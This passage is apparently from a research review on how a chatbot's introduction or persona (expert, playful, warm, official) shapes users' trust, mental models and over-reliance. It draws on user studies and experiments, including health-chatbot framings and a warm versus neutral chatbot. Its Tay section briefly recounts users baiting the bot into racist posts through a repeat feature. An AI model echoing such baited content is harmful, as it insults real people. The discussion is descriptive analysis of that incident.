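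Luger and Sellen noticed that people described Google Now very differently. Nobody called it "he" or "she", and users thought of it as a hands-free way to search, which was fairly accurate. The researchers suspect that a plainer presentation led to more realistic expectations, which is plausible and would favour introducing an assistant as a tool. But two of the five Google Now users were among the four most technical people in the study, and technical people had modest expectations of any assistant. Google Now was also a different product, closely linked to Google's maps.

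Siri's jokes were part of its behaviour, not its launch framing, so the best evidence that a person's starting idea matters comes from the one participant who did not begin with play. Andy, who advised people with physical and mental health problems, had bought an iPhone specifically to see what Siri could do for his clients, and he was much more forgiving of its mistakes than the others. But he had a serious purpose before he started, and no introduction can give everyone such a purpose. The study also excluded people who had tried an assistant and given up, so it probably understates how many were disappointed.

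### Chatbots

The largest collection of ideas about AI from the chatbot era is the American survey by Cheng and colleagues. In each of 12 months, they asked about 1,000 people, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and told them there were no wrong answers. The researchers kept 11,790 metaphors after removing those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them. Over the survey, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer.

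This could reflect warmer marketing, but chatbots also became more fluent over the same period, and more people tried them. The survey's timing makes these explanations hard to separate. Technical problems stopped data collection from May to July 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, and only the answers from August came after that launch. The question was also about AI in general, so an answer could refer to ChatGPT, a robot in a film or the software at someone's bank.

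People's metaphors were related to their attitudes. Together with the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness, the metaphors accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI. Likening AI to a god, a brain or a thief was especially informative, and people who chose "thief" tended to trust AI less. A metaphor may well influence trust, but people who already distrust AI companies are also more likely to think of a thief. Groups that gave more human-like answers did not always trust AI more. Women, older people and people of colour all gave such answers, and older people and people of colour also trusted AI more, but Cheng and colleagues note that women may trust it less than men do.

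Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, studied how people form ideas about particular chatbots. Their 21 participants went through the steps of booking a hotel in New York with both ChatGPT, using an Expedia extension, and Google's Gemini, using Google's own hotel search. Participants then drew where they thought their personal data went. The drawings fell into four types, depending on the role people gave the chatbot. In one type, people saw the chatbot as a representative of the company that made it.

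Participants had simpler and more consistent pictures of ChatGPT than of Gemini. They also trusted it more and had fewer concerns, although people usually prefer to keep their data with one company. Wang and colleagues think the simpler picture produced the trust, but participants' existing opinions of Google and OpenAI could also have produced it. Someone who sees Gemini as Google's representative will probably judge it by their opinion of Google, and a welcome screen is unlikely to change that opinion. The trust in this study concerned privacy, however, and a person can trust a chatbot with their home address while doubting the accuracy of its answers.

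A more consequential mistake is to confuse generating text with searching for it. A search engine finds existing pages, while a language model composes an answer piece by piece, using patterns from its training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists this confusion among the errors that user studies have found. People who make this mistake may take a reference in an answer as proof that the document exists, as did a lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine. The mistake is understandable because some chatbots now also search the web, and answers with and without search results appear in the same window.

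People also misunderstand chatbots' memory. Training fixes the numbers inside a model, and the model does not keep learning from each conversation. It can use what is in the current conversation, and the product built around it may store notes about the user separately. Lin finds that people don't distinguish between these, and believe either that a chatbot remembers everything about them or that it remembers nothing. A user who believes it remembers everything might correct an error once and trust the chatbot never to repeat it.

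Lin also describes how slogans become folk theories. For example, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of language models that covered their size, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like text. People have since reduced it to the idea that a chatbot can only repeat what it has read. Researchers and policymakers hold such theories, as do ordinary users. Most of Lin's examples come from critics, journalists and academics, but a maker's slogan could also become a folk theory. "PhD-level intelligence" is at least as easy to remember as "stochastic parrots", and even easier to repeat without knowing about the tests behind it. Lin does not measure how many people believe each slogan or where they heard it.

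### How users explain a chatbot's mistakes

People with different levels of experience interpret a chatbot's mistakes differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of reactions to nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with chatbots, treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had done it of its own accord, found it uncanny, and became more afraid of AI in general. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) also saw intent in a chatbot's behaviour, and interpreted flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them. The researchers warn that people who attribute intentions to a chatbot may also give it the trust or empathy they would give a person.

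Even long experience may not settle people's theories of a chatbot. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT, and many complained that the models were harming their writing, thinking or skills but kept using them. The researchers describe a cycle in which a student notices a risk when the model fails, for example by inventing a fact. The student then checks answers or rewords requests, and finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, perhaps that the model saves time or that everyone else is using one. The next failure starts the cycle again.

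The students Viana and colleagues interviewed switched between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. The researchers draw on earlier work to explain why this can help a theory persist. People who see a machine as a social actor capable of "missteps" can forgive an error without reconsidering how reliable the machine is. The study didn't test whether switching caused students to forgive more errors. The researchers also interviewed each student only once, so their account of how views developed depends on the students' memories.

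Siri's users, by contrast, gave up on a task after a handful of failures. One reason for the difference is presumably that chatbots do much more. The students also felt that they would fall behind if they stopped, whereas someone who abandoned Siri only had to type. Since these students relied on systems they openly distrusted, continued use may not mean that people still believe a flattering introduction.

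### How far the findings on feeds apply to chatbots

| | Feeds | Voice assistants | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users know at first | Many don't know that an algorithm is choosing | A named program is answering | A named program is answering |
| Typical fault | A missing post, which nobody notices | A misheard request, usually obvious | A wrong answer that can look right |
| What users decide | What to "like", post or hide | Which tasks to attempt | Which tasks to attempt and what to check |
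| Can it describe itself? | No | Only within narrow limits | Yes, sometimes wrongly |

The best-known finding about feeds is that many people don't know an algorithm is there. This can't apply to chatbots, because people who use ChatGPT know they are using a program. Facebook launched the News Feed publicly in 2006, and the protests were so fierce that the company apologised and changed it. Even so, most of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed years later did not know that the feed left anything out. So a public launch can fail to teach users something as important as the fact that a feed is filtered.

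The percentages from the interviews by DeVito and colleagues don't transfer to chatbots either. Their participants wanted to know who would see their photos, and could learn something by posting one and counting the "likes". A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets a fluent answer, but can't tell whether it is right without checking elsewhere. Experience may therefore correct people's theories of a chatbot's accuracy less than it corrected their theories of feeds or Siri. If so, the introduction could influence people more, but so could the chatbot's confident tone.

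Users can also ask a chatbot how it works, whether it looked something up or whether it will remember a correction, which they could never do with a feed. The chatbot generates these answers the same way as any other reply, so they can be plausible but false. The information comes from the platform, but users are told it rather than observing it, so it fits neither of the categories that DeVito and colleagues used. It also differs from launch framing, because the maker trains the chatbot but does not write each reply. Many users may still take the answers for official descriptions.

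People seem to explain unfamiliar systems of all three kinds by comparing them to something they know. Facebook users drew on friendship, Siri users on human conversation, and ChatGPT users on search engines. The studies involved different people and methods over more than ten years, which makes the pattern fairly convincing. A maker who calls an assistant an expert or a friend is suggesting a comparison, which people may adopt if they have no better one.

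How often that happens is unknown. None of the interview studies recorded which advertisements or welcome screens participants had seen, and participants might not have remembered them. When people did name their sources, they mostly mentioned their own experience and what friends had told them. This is evidence against the idea that the maker's words dominate, but it isn't decisive, because people can absorb a comparison without remembering where it came from. They may also have interpreted their own experience with the maker's comparison already in mind. Experiments can separate the effect of the maker's words from the effect of experience, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports one on messages about language models.

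## Does introducing an assistant as an expert make people rely on it too much?

People who read that a system is advanced tend to follow it more closely. This is over-reliance only if they follow it when it is wrong, and few experiments that vary how a system is described include any wrong answers. In one that did, health workers accepted the fewest errors from the chatbot that spoke with official authority.

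### A student's model or Meta's

The experiment closest to launching an assistant as an oracle used practice job interviews. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 students each answered 13 interview questions. Human coders scored each student's answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for signs of anxiety, such as filler words and long pauses. A few days later, the students saw these scores and believed that an AI had produced them.

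Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI with a simple decision-tree algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it as a deep neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles. The descriptions also labelled the model's complexity "Basic" or "Advanced". Everyone had to pass a quiz on what they had read. The coders used the same procedure for both groups.

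Before reading the description, the students scored six of their own answers. Afterwards, they scored these again, along with six others, while seeing the AI's scores. The "advanced" group's scores were closer to the AI's (r = 0.42, where 0.3 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.5 a large one). This group also moved its earlier scores further towards the AI's (r = 0.44). The second measure includes only answers where the student's first score differed from the AI's by at least five points, so students who already agreed with the AI don't count as persuaded.

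The "advanced" group also agreed more with the AI's written advice (r = 0.33) and said they were more willing to apply it (r = 0.31). The evidence for these two results is weaker, because the researchers compared the groups on six measures and only the two results about scores would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

Neither reported trust (p = 0.27) nor willingness to use the system in future (p = 0.06) differed significantly between the groups. Chu and colleagues suggest that the description affected reliance but not trust. That may be right, but with 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. A maker who had only asked these students about trust might have concluded that the description didn't matter.

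The study does not show that the "advanced" group relied on the AI too much. Chu and colleagues planted no mistakes in the feedback, and trained coders may well be better than a nervous student at judging how nervous the student sounded. The students who moved furthest towards the scores could have ended up more accurate. Giving more weight to a system that seems better built is also reasonable, provided the description is true.

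We also can't tell which part of the description persuaded the students, because the developer, the algorithm and the training data all changed together. The students came from computer science courses and probably understood the technical terms, but other people might ignore the mention of a neural network and respond only to the name Meta.

### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

Other researchers have described AI systems that don't exist. They borrow the method from medicine, where patients can feel better after taking a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, because they expect it to work.

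In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word-unscrambling puzzles, but no AI was adjusting them. In the second of two experiments, 75 participants attempted 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They had solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it.

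The first experiment, with 255 people, found no effect on scores either. In the second, people who expected the most help from the AI did gain slightly more from its supposed presence (r = 0.28). The researchers couldn't assign optimism at random, so this correlation doesn't show that optimism improved anyone's score.

An unflattering introduction may not lower expectations much. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters that flashed for a twentieth of a second. One group read that an AI adjusting the pace of the task was "cutting-edge" and "reliable" and had improved people's performance. The other read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had made people perform worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. They did slightly better, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead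 of 89.4%. The description had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy.

The researchers then gave the negative description to another 90 people online. Those who had to answer every question about it correctly before continuing no longer expected more right answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. These people had apparently formed a high opinion of AI before the study, and the description wasn't enough to undo it. A modest welcome screen could fail for the same reason. However, only 27 of the 64 people in the laboratory fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task, so some may have ignored the description because they doubted this.

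Labelling an ordinary computer mouse as "AI" raised people's expectations of it but did not significantly change their results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an office mouse. They told the students that an AI was helping in two of the three rounds, and staged a connection error to make the claim convincing. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for the "AI" versions. The students missed 9.0% of targets with the plain mouse, and 8.2% and 9.0% with the two "AI" versions. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly either, although several told the interviewer that an "AI" version felt smoother or faster.

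None of these sham systems gave advice, so people had no wrong answers to accept. The experiments are evidence about people's beliefs and their own performance. Von Felten and colleagues cite a study by Leffrang and Mueller that did test advice. It found that calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. The label alone may be too weak to change reliance. The interview students had read about a famous company and a huge set of training data, which gave them more reason to defer.

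### Overselling real chatbots

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans were each given one of six working GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw the page of a stronger model from the same family, and a third saw the page of a weaker one.

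Before using the model, people who had been given an oversold description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those given an undersold one. Both groups then used their model to recreate a picture, draft a job application message and invent funny acronyms. The gap in ratings narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the work depended on which model people actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

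The one sign of greater reliance was on the acronym task, where the oversold group submitted text closer to the model's own wording. On a scale where 1 is an exact copy, its similarity was 0.32, compared with 0.17 in the undersold group. But the best model can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold group had the weakest models and two-thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. People may have copied more because of what those models produced, not how they were introduced. Even if the introduction did increase copying, that isn't a mistake when the acronym is funny.

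Morabito and colleagues plausibly suggest that quality stayed the same because a chatbot produces most of the text when people write with it, whatever they think of it. People who ask it for advice, however, have to decide whether to accept the answer, and that decision determines whether they end up right. An expert label should therefore matter more for a question about a drug dose than for a draft email.

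### Right and wrong advice from health chatbots

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) studied this kind of decision and, unlike the experiments above, deliberately included wrong answers. The researchers showed mock-ups of WhatsApp chats to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. Most of the workers had a high-school education or less, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

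The chatbot came in four versions with different names and pictures. For example, the plain version said to give a tuberculosis vaccine at birth, or within the first year if missed. A second version said that 84% of health workers in the area did this. The friendly version attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow health worker nearby, and the official version cited health department guidelines.

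Each worker read four answers and said whether she would follow each one. Two were about routine matters with a clear answer, and two were about situations where the official answer was hard to carry out, such as when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. Half of the answers across the study were wrong.

| Version | Wrong answers accepted: routine | Wrong answers accepted: difficult | Right answers rejected: routine | Right answers rejected: difficult |
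|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 55.6% | 53.3% | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| What most colleagues do | 57.1% | 80.0% | 13.3% | 28.6% |
| A colleague's story (friendly) | 90.0% | 100.0% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| Health department (official) | 9.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.1% |

Workers rejected almost all of the official version's mistakes while still following about nine in ten of its right answers. They accepted nearly all of the friendly version's answers, and on routine questions they accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones. They also liked the friendly version best, which won 53 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons, while the official version won 11. A maker who chose the design users preferred would have picked the one that led to the most over-reliance.

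In interviews, workers said that the official tone made them more careful. One who already knew the right answer to a question said she noticed the mistake in the official reply because "I slowed down and compared". The friendly version made workers less careful. One worker read in it that a child who missed a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard of this, but assumed it was a new rule because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice.

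Another possible reason the official version worked is that its answers made claims the workers could check. The workers had learned the government's guidelines in training, so they could compare a false claim about those guidelines with what they remembered. A story about a colleague who stopped trying to persuade a family is harder to reject, because it could be true even if the colleague was wrong to stop.

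The percentages are based on small numbers. With the official version, workers accepted one wrong answer out of 11 and one out of 14. With the friendly version, they accepted 18 out of 20 and all 16. A few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably but wouldn't close such a large gap. The workers were also saying what they would do rather than treating patients.

Each answer also named its source again, so the study didn't test the introduction alone. An introduction that people read once might have a weaker effect. A health department is also a different kind of authority from an "expert" AI, because it has published rules that users can compare an answer with, whereas "PhD-level intelligence" gives them nothing to compare it with. The study is good evidence that authority doesn't always increase over-reliance, but it does little to show that calling a chatbot an expert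 is safe.

### Whether users can spot the mistakes

A simple calculation helps to explain these results. Suppose people reject an answer for one of two reasons. They may spot a mistake, which they do for a share *d* of the wrong answers. Or they may reject it out of general caution, which they do for a share *s* of all the answers in which they have spotted nothing. Then:

over-reliance = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*)

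If people never mistake a right answer for a wrong one, under-reliance is simply *s*.

Suppose that an expert label makes people less cautious, so that *s* falls from 30% to 10%. If they can't spot any mistakes, over-reliance rises from 70% to 90%. If they can spot 80% of them, it rises only from 14% to 18%. In both cases under-reliance falls by 20 points, so the label could do more good than harm if most answers are right and the mistakes have minor consequences.

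The label could also make people check less. If *d* fell from 80% to 40% at the same time, over-reliance would rise from 14% to 54%. Much of the danger in an expert label may come from this reduced checking.

We can apply the same formula to the health workers if we combine the routine and difficult questions. Workers spotted about 35% of the mistakes with the plain version and about 91% with the official version. Their general caution hardly differed, at 16% and 10% respectively. These are rough estimates from few answers, but they suggest that the official version made workers better at finding mistakes without making them more suspicious overall.

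An expert label should do the most harm when people can't work out the answer themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of difficult puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's help, so the AI was clearly worth using. When a language model explained the AI's suggestions, they agreed with 84.2% of the right ones but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers did not vary how they introduced the AI. People who did so badly alone had little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion, whatever they had read about the AI. An expert label can make this worse only for people who would otherwise have rejected the suggestion.

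Few studies test this prediction directly. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance, although it can change people's behaviour considerably. An ideal experiment would introduce an assistant as an expert in the same way to everyone, give people easy and hard questions, and count the wrong answers they accept on each.

Calling an assistant an expert should backfire when its failures are obvious, because they contrast with the label. A customer whose "expert" books a hotel in the wrong city may then reject its good suggestions too. In the travel-planning study by Khadpe and colleagues, people were less willing to adopt a chatbot after a comparison that implied high competence. The timing of errors probably matters too, since Chu and colleagues cite research in which early errors reduced reliance for longer than late ones.

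*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* cites several studies in which people relied more on a system after learning how accurate it was. According to *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), telling people that a system is accurate can raise their reliance on it up to a point, but seeing it make correct recommendations has a stronger effect. More reliance isn't necessarily a problem, because people who learn that a system is right 95% of the time and follow it more often may be better calibrated than before.

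Users of a general-purpose chatbot can see some of its failures but not others. A programmer quickly finds out when its code doesn't run, but may never learn that a legal case it cited was invented. Calling the chatbot an expert could therefore make the same person too dismissive of its code and too trusting of its citations. A study that averaged the two tasks together might find no effect.

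## Does a playful introduction make people more careful or more careless?

Developers who worry that calling an assistant an "expert" will lead to disappointment can introduce it as a beginner, a child or a joker instead. This might make people more careful, since they don't expect a child to get the facts right. It might also make them careless, since people seldom check something they aren't taking seriously. Researchers have tested parts of this question, but they have mostly measured how much people liked an assistant, not how many of its mistakes they accepted.

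### A travel bot modelled on a toddler

Khadpe and colleagues ran the main experiments on unflattering introductions. In the first, 140 Americans planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by chatting with what they thought was a bot. Beforehand, four groups each read a different comparison, which likened the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A fifth group read no comparison. The "bot" was one of five customer-service workers, who searched a small database of flights and hotels, kept their replies emotionally neutral, and said so when they had no answer.

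The researchers also showed the four comparisons to 80 other people, who never used the bot, and asked how interested they would be in trying it. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it (description only) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
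| Intention to adopt it, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal by contrast, arguing that people forgive gaps in a beginner's knowledge but not in an expert's. However, the bot beat expectations on average under both descriptions. Its usability rating rose from 3.10 before the chat to 3.58 after it when it was introduced as an "expert", and by about 1.6 points when it was introduced as a "beginner". The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a bot that exceeds their expectations by more, but it provides little evidence about how they react to an "expert" that fails. The review *From robots to chatbots* summarises a study that did include failures, in which people talked to a chatbot that was supposed to offer support. They judged an "expert" more harshly when it gave generic replies,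 and thought well of a non-expert that responded to what they had said.

Mild modesty may not be enough to produce the effect. In another experiment, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions that all suggested warmth but differed in the competence they suggested. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for a "trained professional", and the last three did not differ significantly. A label such as "beta" is probably closer to "young student" than to "toddler". The toddler's score may also have been higher partly because people enjoyed the absurdity of a toddler who could book flights.

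When the comparison led people to expect a warm bot, they had longer conversations (101 words on average, against 82), spent about four minutes more on them, and were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85). They were not significantly more willing to adopt it. The researchers noticed that these people asked more questions about luggage, hotel amenities and similar details, often ones the bot couldn't answer. Asking more questions gives people more chances to discover what an assistant can't do, so a warm introduction could in principle help them understand the assistant more accurately.

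The people who rated the bot after the chat had been paid to use it. Outside a study, few people would try the "toddler" and be pleasantly surprised, because interest in trying it averaged only 1.63, compared with 3.35 for the "trained professional". Khadpe and colleagues suggest that makers could attract people by describing the assistant as competent, then lower expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having it introduce itself as a trainee.

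The more serious limit for the question of carelessness is that the bot gave no wrong answers for people to accept. The workers admitted when they didn't know something, whereas a language model may invent an answer. Wanting to use a bot again is also different from believing it. Each person used the bot only once, for 15 to 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether the "toddler" kept its advantage after the surprise wore off.

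The "toddler" metaphor is also an imperfect stand-in for a playful launch, because a playful assistant need not seem incompetent. Khadpe and colleagues asked 50 online workers to rate the descriptions of five real chatbots, including Tay's line about having "zero chill". The workers placed all five between "recent graduate" and "trained professional" for competence, and rated Tay very low for warmth. Some may have recognised Tay and remembered how it ended, which would have lowered its warmth score. But on these ratings, Tay's cheeky introduction resembled the "shrewd executive" more than the "toddler". Grok's launch also combined jokes with a claim to competence.

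### How humour could affect checking

One hypothesis is that a joke makes people more careful. It suggests that little is at stake and that the assistant is not an authority, so people expect less of it and doubt its answers more. The opposing hypothesis is that a joke relaxes people, so they don't look for mistakes.

A playful introduction could make people more cautious in general but worse at spotting mistakes. The formula used above for expert labels, (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*), separates these effects. Suppose people spot 40% of an assistant's mistakes (*d*) and reject 10% of everything else out of general caution (*s*). The table shows what happens if humour raises caution to 30%, lowers the share of mistakes spotted to 20%, or does both.

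| Effect of humour | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 10% |
| More caution | 42% | 30% |
| Fewer mistakes spotted | 72% | 10% |
| Both | 56% | 30% |

When both effects occur, people accept about as many wrong answers as before but reject three times as many right ones, so the assistant becomes much less useful to them.

A modest introduction could also backfire later. Someone who expects a toddler and gets competent travel advice may decide that the assistant is far better than its maker admitted and stop checking its answers. The high adoption ratings for the "toddler" are consistent with this but don't show that it happens.

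Experiments on humour have mostly looked at outcomes other than how careful people are. *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (2021) compared three versions of an agent that people teach, one that told jokes, one that made fun of itself and one that did neither. The researchers asked people how intelligent, likeable and funny they found the agent. The self-mocking version is close to what a modest, playful maker might write, but people who are teaching an agent are not relying on its answers. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, 129 students in Shenzhen saw either a neutral learning assistant or a humorous one, which suggested that maths problems "might just be a little shy". The study was about students' emotions, and because the humorous assistant also spoke in the first person,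 any difference in emotions could not be attributed to the jokes alone.

### A cheerful chatbot that is wrong half the time

The best evidence on whether a friendly manner makes people accept mistakes is *The Decision to Verify*, a study from May 2026. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. For every participant, three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong.

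Half the participants got a neutral chatbot and half got a warm one. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers so that the facts would stay the same. It opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers and could search the web or ask other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

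People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. The estimated odds of agreeing were about twice as high (log-odds effect 0.72, standard error 0.33, p = 0.030), so someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's mistakes would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from a tiny increase to nearly four times the odds is plausible. Warmth was also significant in only one of the paper's nine statistical models, so the finding could easily be a fluke.

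The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But it was almost as large for right answers, at 0.66, and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a warm manner makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. In terms of the formula, it lowers general caution, so it should reduce under-reliance as well as increase over-reliance.

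Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong (p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth may partly have moved people from one wrong answer to another without changing their accuracy.

There was also no sign that warmth made people check less. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. If the effect on agreement is real, it probably came after people had finished searching, when they weighed conflicting information. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

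These results are some evidence against the idea that a light tone makes people careful, as is the finding that users in Rajasthan almost always accepted the friendly health chatbot's mistakes. But the researchers varied the chatbot's manner in every answer, not its introduction, and a sentence that people read once may well have a weaker effect. The warm chatbot was also enthusiastic, not cheeky. "Amazing question!" flatters the user, whereas a sarcastic assistant might make people wary.

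### Tay and Xiaoice

A separate question is whether a cheeky introduction encourages harmful use, such as baiting an assistant. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016. Slate (2016) reported that day that Tay talked like a 19-year-old woman and called itself an "A.I. fam from the internet that's got zero chill". Within 16 hours, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, some about real people, and Microsoft took it offline.

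Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people cooperated with Xiaoice, Microsoft's "empathetic ear", because they expected warmth, as participants did with the warm comparisons in the travel experiment. They also cite Woebot and Replika, two warm chatbots whose descriptions suggested about as much competence as Tay's but which users received much better. Both had users in the West, which partly answers the objection that China explains the difference between Xiaoice and Tay. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), a summary one of them wrote for a general audience, omits their caution about how much the descriptions can explain.

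Tay's and Xiaoice's introductions were more alike than this explanation suggests. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Xiaoice's designers, describes its Chinese persona as an 18-year-old girl who is sympathetic and affectionate and "has a wonderful sense of humor". Both bots were therefore presented as funny young women. One of the phrases that Khadpe and colleagues quote as Xiaoice's description, "empathetic social chatbot", comes from this technical paper. It appeared four years after the launch, so few Chinese teenagers can have read it before their first chat.

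In Tay's launch text, Microsoft told people that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (reproduced in Snopes, 2016). This let users know that their messages would change the bot, which gave anyone who wanted to corrupt it a reason to try. If the introduction contributed to what happened, this sentence may have mattered more than the slang.

The bots' designs differed too. Neowin reports that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they said, so they could produce an offensive post just by dictating it. Zhou and colleagues cleaned the data Xiaoice drew its replies from and wrote some replies by hand to prevent offensive ones. The AI researcher Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, thought that Microsoft should have known better with Tay because other bot makers already worked to a higher standard.

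The platforms may have mattered as much. Tay posted on Twitter, where other people could see a successful provocation and copy it. Xiaoice was also on Weibo, which is public, but it ran largely on messaging apps such as WeChat and QQ, where most people chat privately, so a troll had much less to gain from shocking it.

Censorship is another possible explanation. The journalist Peter Bright, quoted by Santa Clara University, pointed out that Chinese users risked losing their accounts if they posted forbidden material, and that censors would delete it anyway. Censorship can't fully explain Xiaoice's popularity, because Microsoft also released versions in Japan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Zhou and colleagues report one American conversation that lasted almost 24 hours, but not how much abuse each version received, so censorship could still explain part of the difference in trolling.

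Xiaoice's warm persona didn't prevent embarrassment. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the Chinese company Tencent removed the chatbot from a chat app in 2017 after it gave politically unwelcome answers, including that its "China dream is to go to America".

Whether a bot was withdrawn is a poor measure of how badly people treated it. Microsoft withdrew Tay because of what it posted. A bot that received just as many insults but never repeated them could have stayed online for years. Zhou and colleagues print a long conversation in which a user calls Xiaoice stupid, shameless and a liar, then says they are falling in love with it. The designers present this as an example of how Xiaoice wins people's trust.

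Microsoft described Tay's successor, Zo, more warmly, as "always down to chat", while still promising laughs. But Fortune (2016) reports that Zo also declined to discuss politics. Because Microsoft changed the description and the safeguards together, we can't tell from Zo's reception which of them made a difference.

### Does a cheeky persona invite provocation?

No experiment seems to have given some people a cheeky introduction to a chatbot and others a plain one, then counted how often each group provoked it. The closest evidence comes from Khadpe and colleagues, who sorted the words participants used in the travel conversations into categories, including positive and negative emotion. They found no significant differences between the personas. Even the "inexperienced teenager", which people had rated as neither competent nor warm, did not receive noticeably angrier messages. This is only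 weak evidence against the idea that an unflattering persona provokes people, because paid participants with flights to book had little reason to provoke a travel chatbot. The researchers suggest studying open-ended conversations, where people's behaviour might vary more.

Many people insult chatbots however the maker has introduced them. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites studies in which verbal abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. Up to 30% of the messages to Mitsuku, another of Khadpe and colleagues' examples, were antisocial. That is well within this range, although they connect it with the chatbot's boastful description as the best in the world.

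Some of this abuse is testing. In their survey of chatbot research, *How should my chatbot interact?*, Chaves and Gerosa (2019) find that people often abuse a bot to see how it will react, and that testing and insults tend to be more frequent when a bot will talk about anything. A playful introduction could increase such testing without making people more hostile. The testing might even reduce over-reliance, because a user who has tricked an assistant into saying something ridiculous has seen that it can be wrong.

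Whether insulting a chatbot matters is debatable. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that insults don't hurt the assistant, so the main concern is whether people carry the habit over to other people or whether it feeds a sexist culture. Tay caused more direct harm because its posts insulted real people. To prevent that, a maker can limit what the assistant will say, however it is introduced.

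An introduction can also affect who uses an assistant. Before choosing Xiaoice's persona, Zhou and colleagues examined the conversations of millions of people and identified "desired" users, who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most were young women, so the designers created a persona to suit them. If the persona worked as intended, it may have attracted polite people without making anyone more polite. Similarly, "Zero chill" could have attracted people who were already inclined to be hostile.

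An experiment could separate these effects by letting some people choose between a cheeky and a plain version of the same chatbot and randomly assigning the rest. If abuse differed between the versions only among people who chose, the introduction would have sorted people without changing how they behaved. Grok's introduction would be harder to test this way because it also promised answers to "spicy questions", which would give people a practical reason to choose Grok even if xAI had made the promise without jokes.

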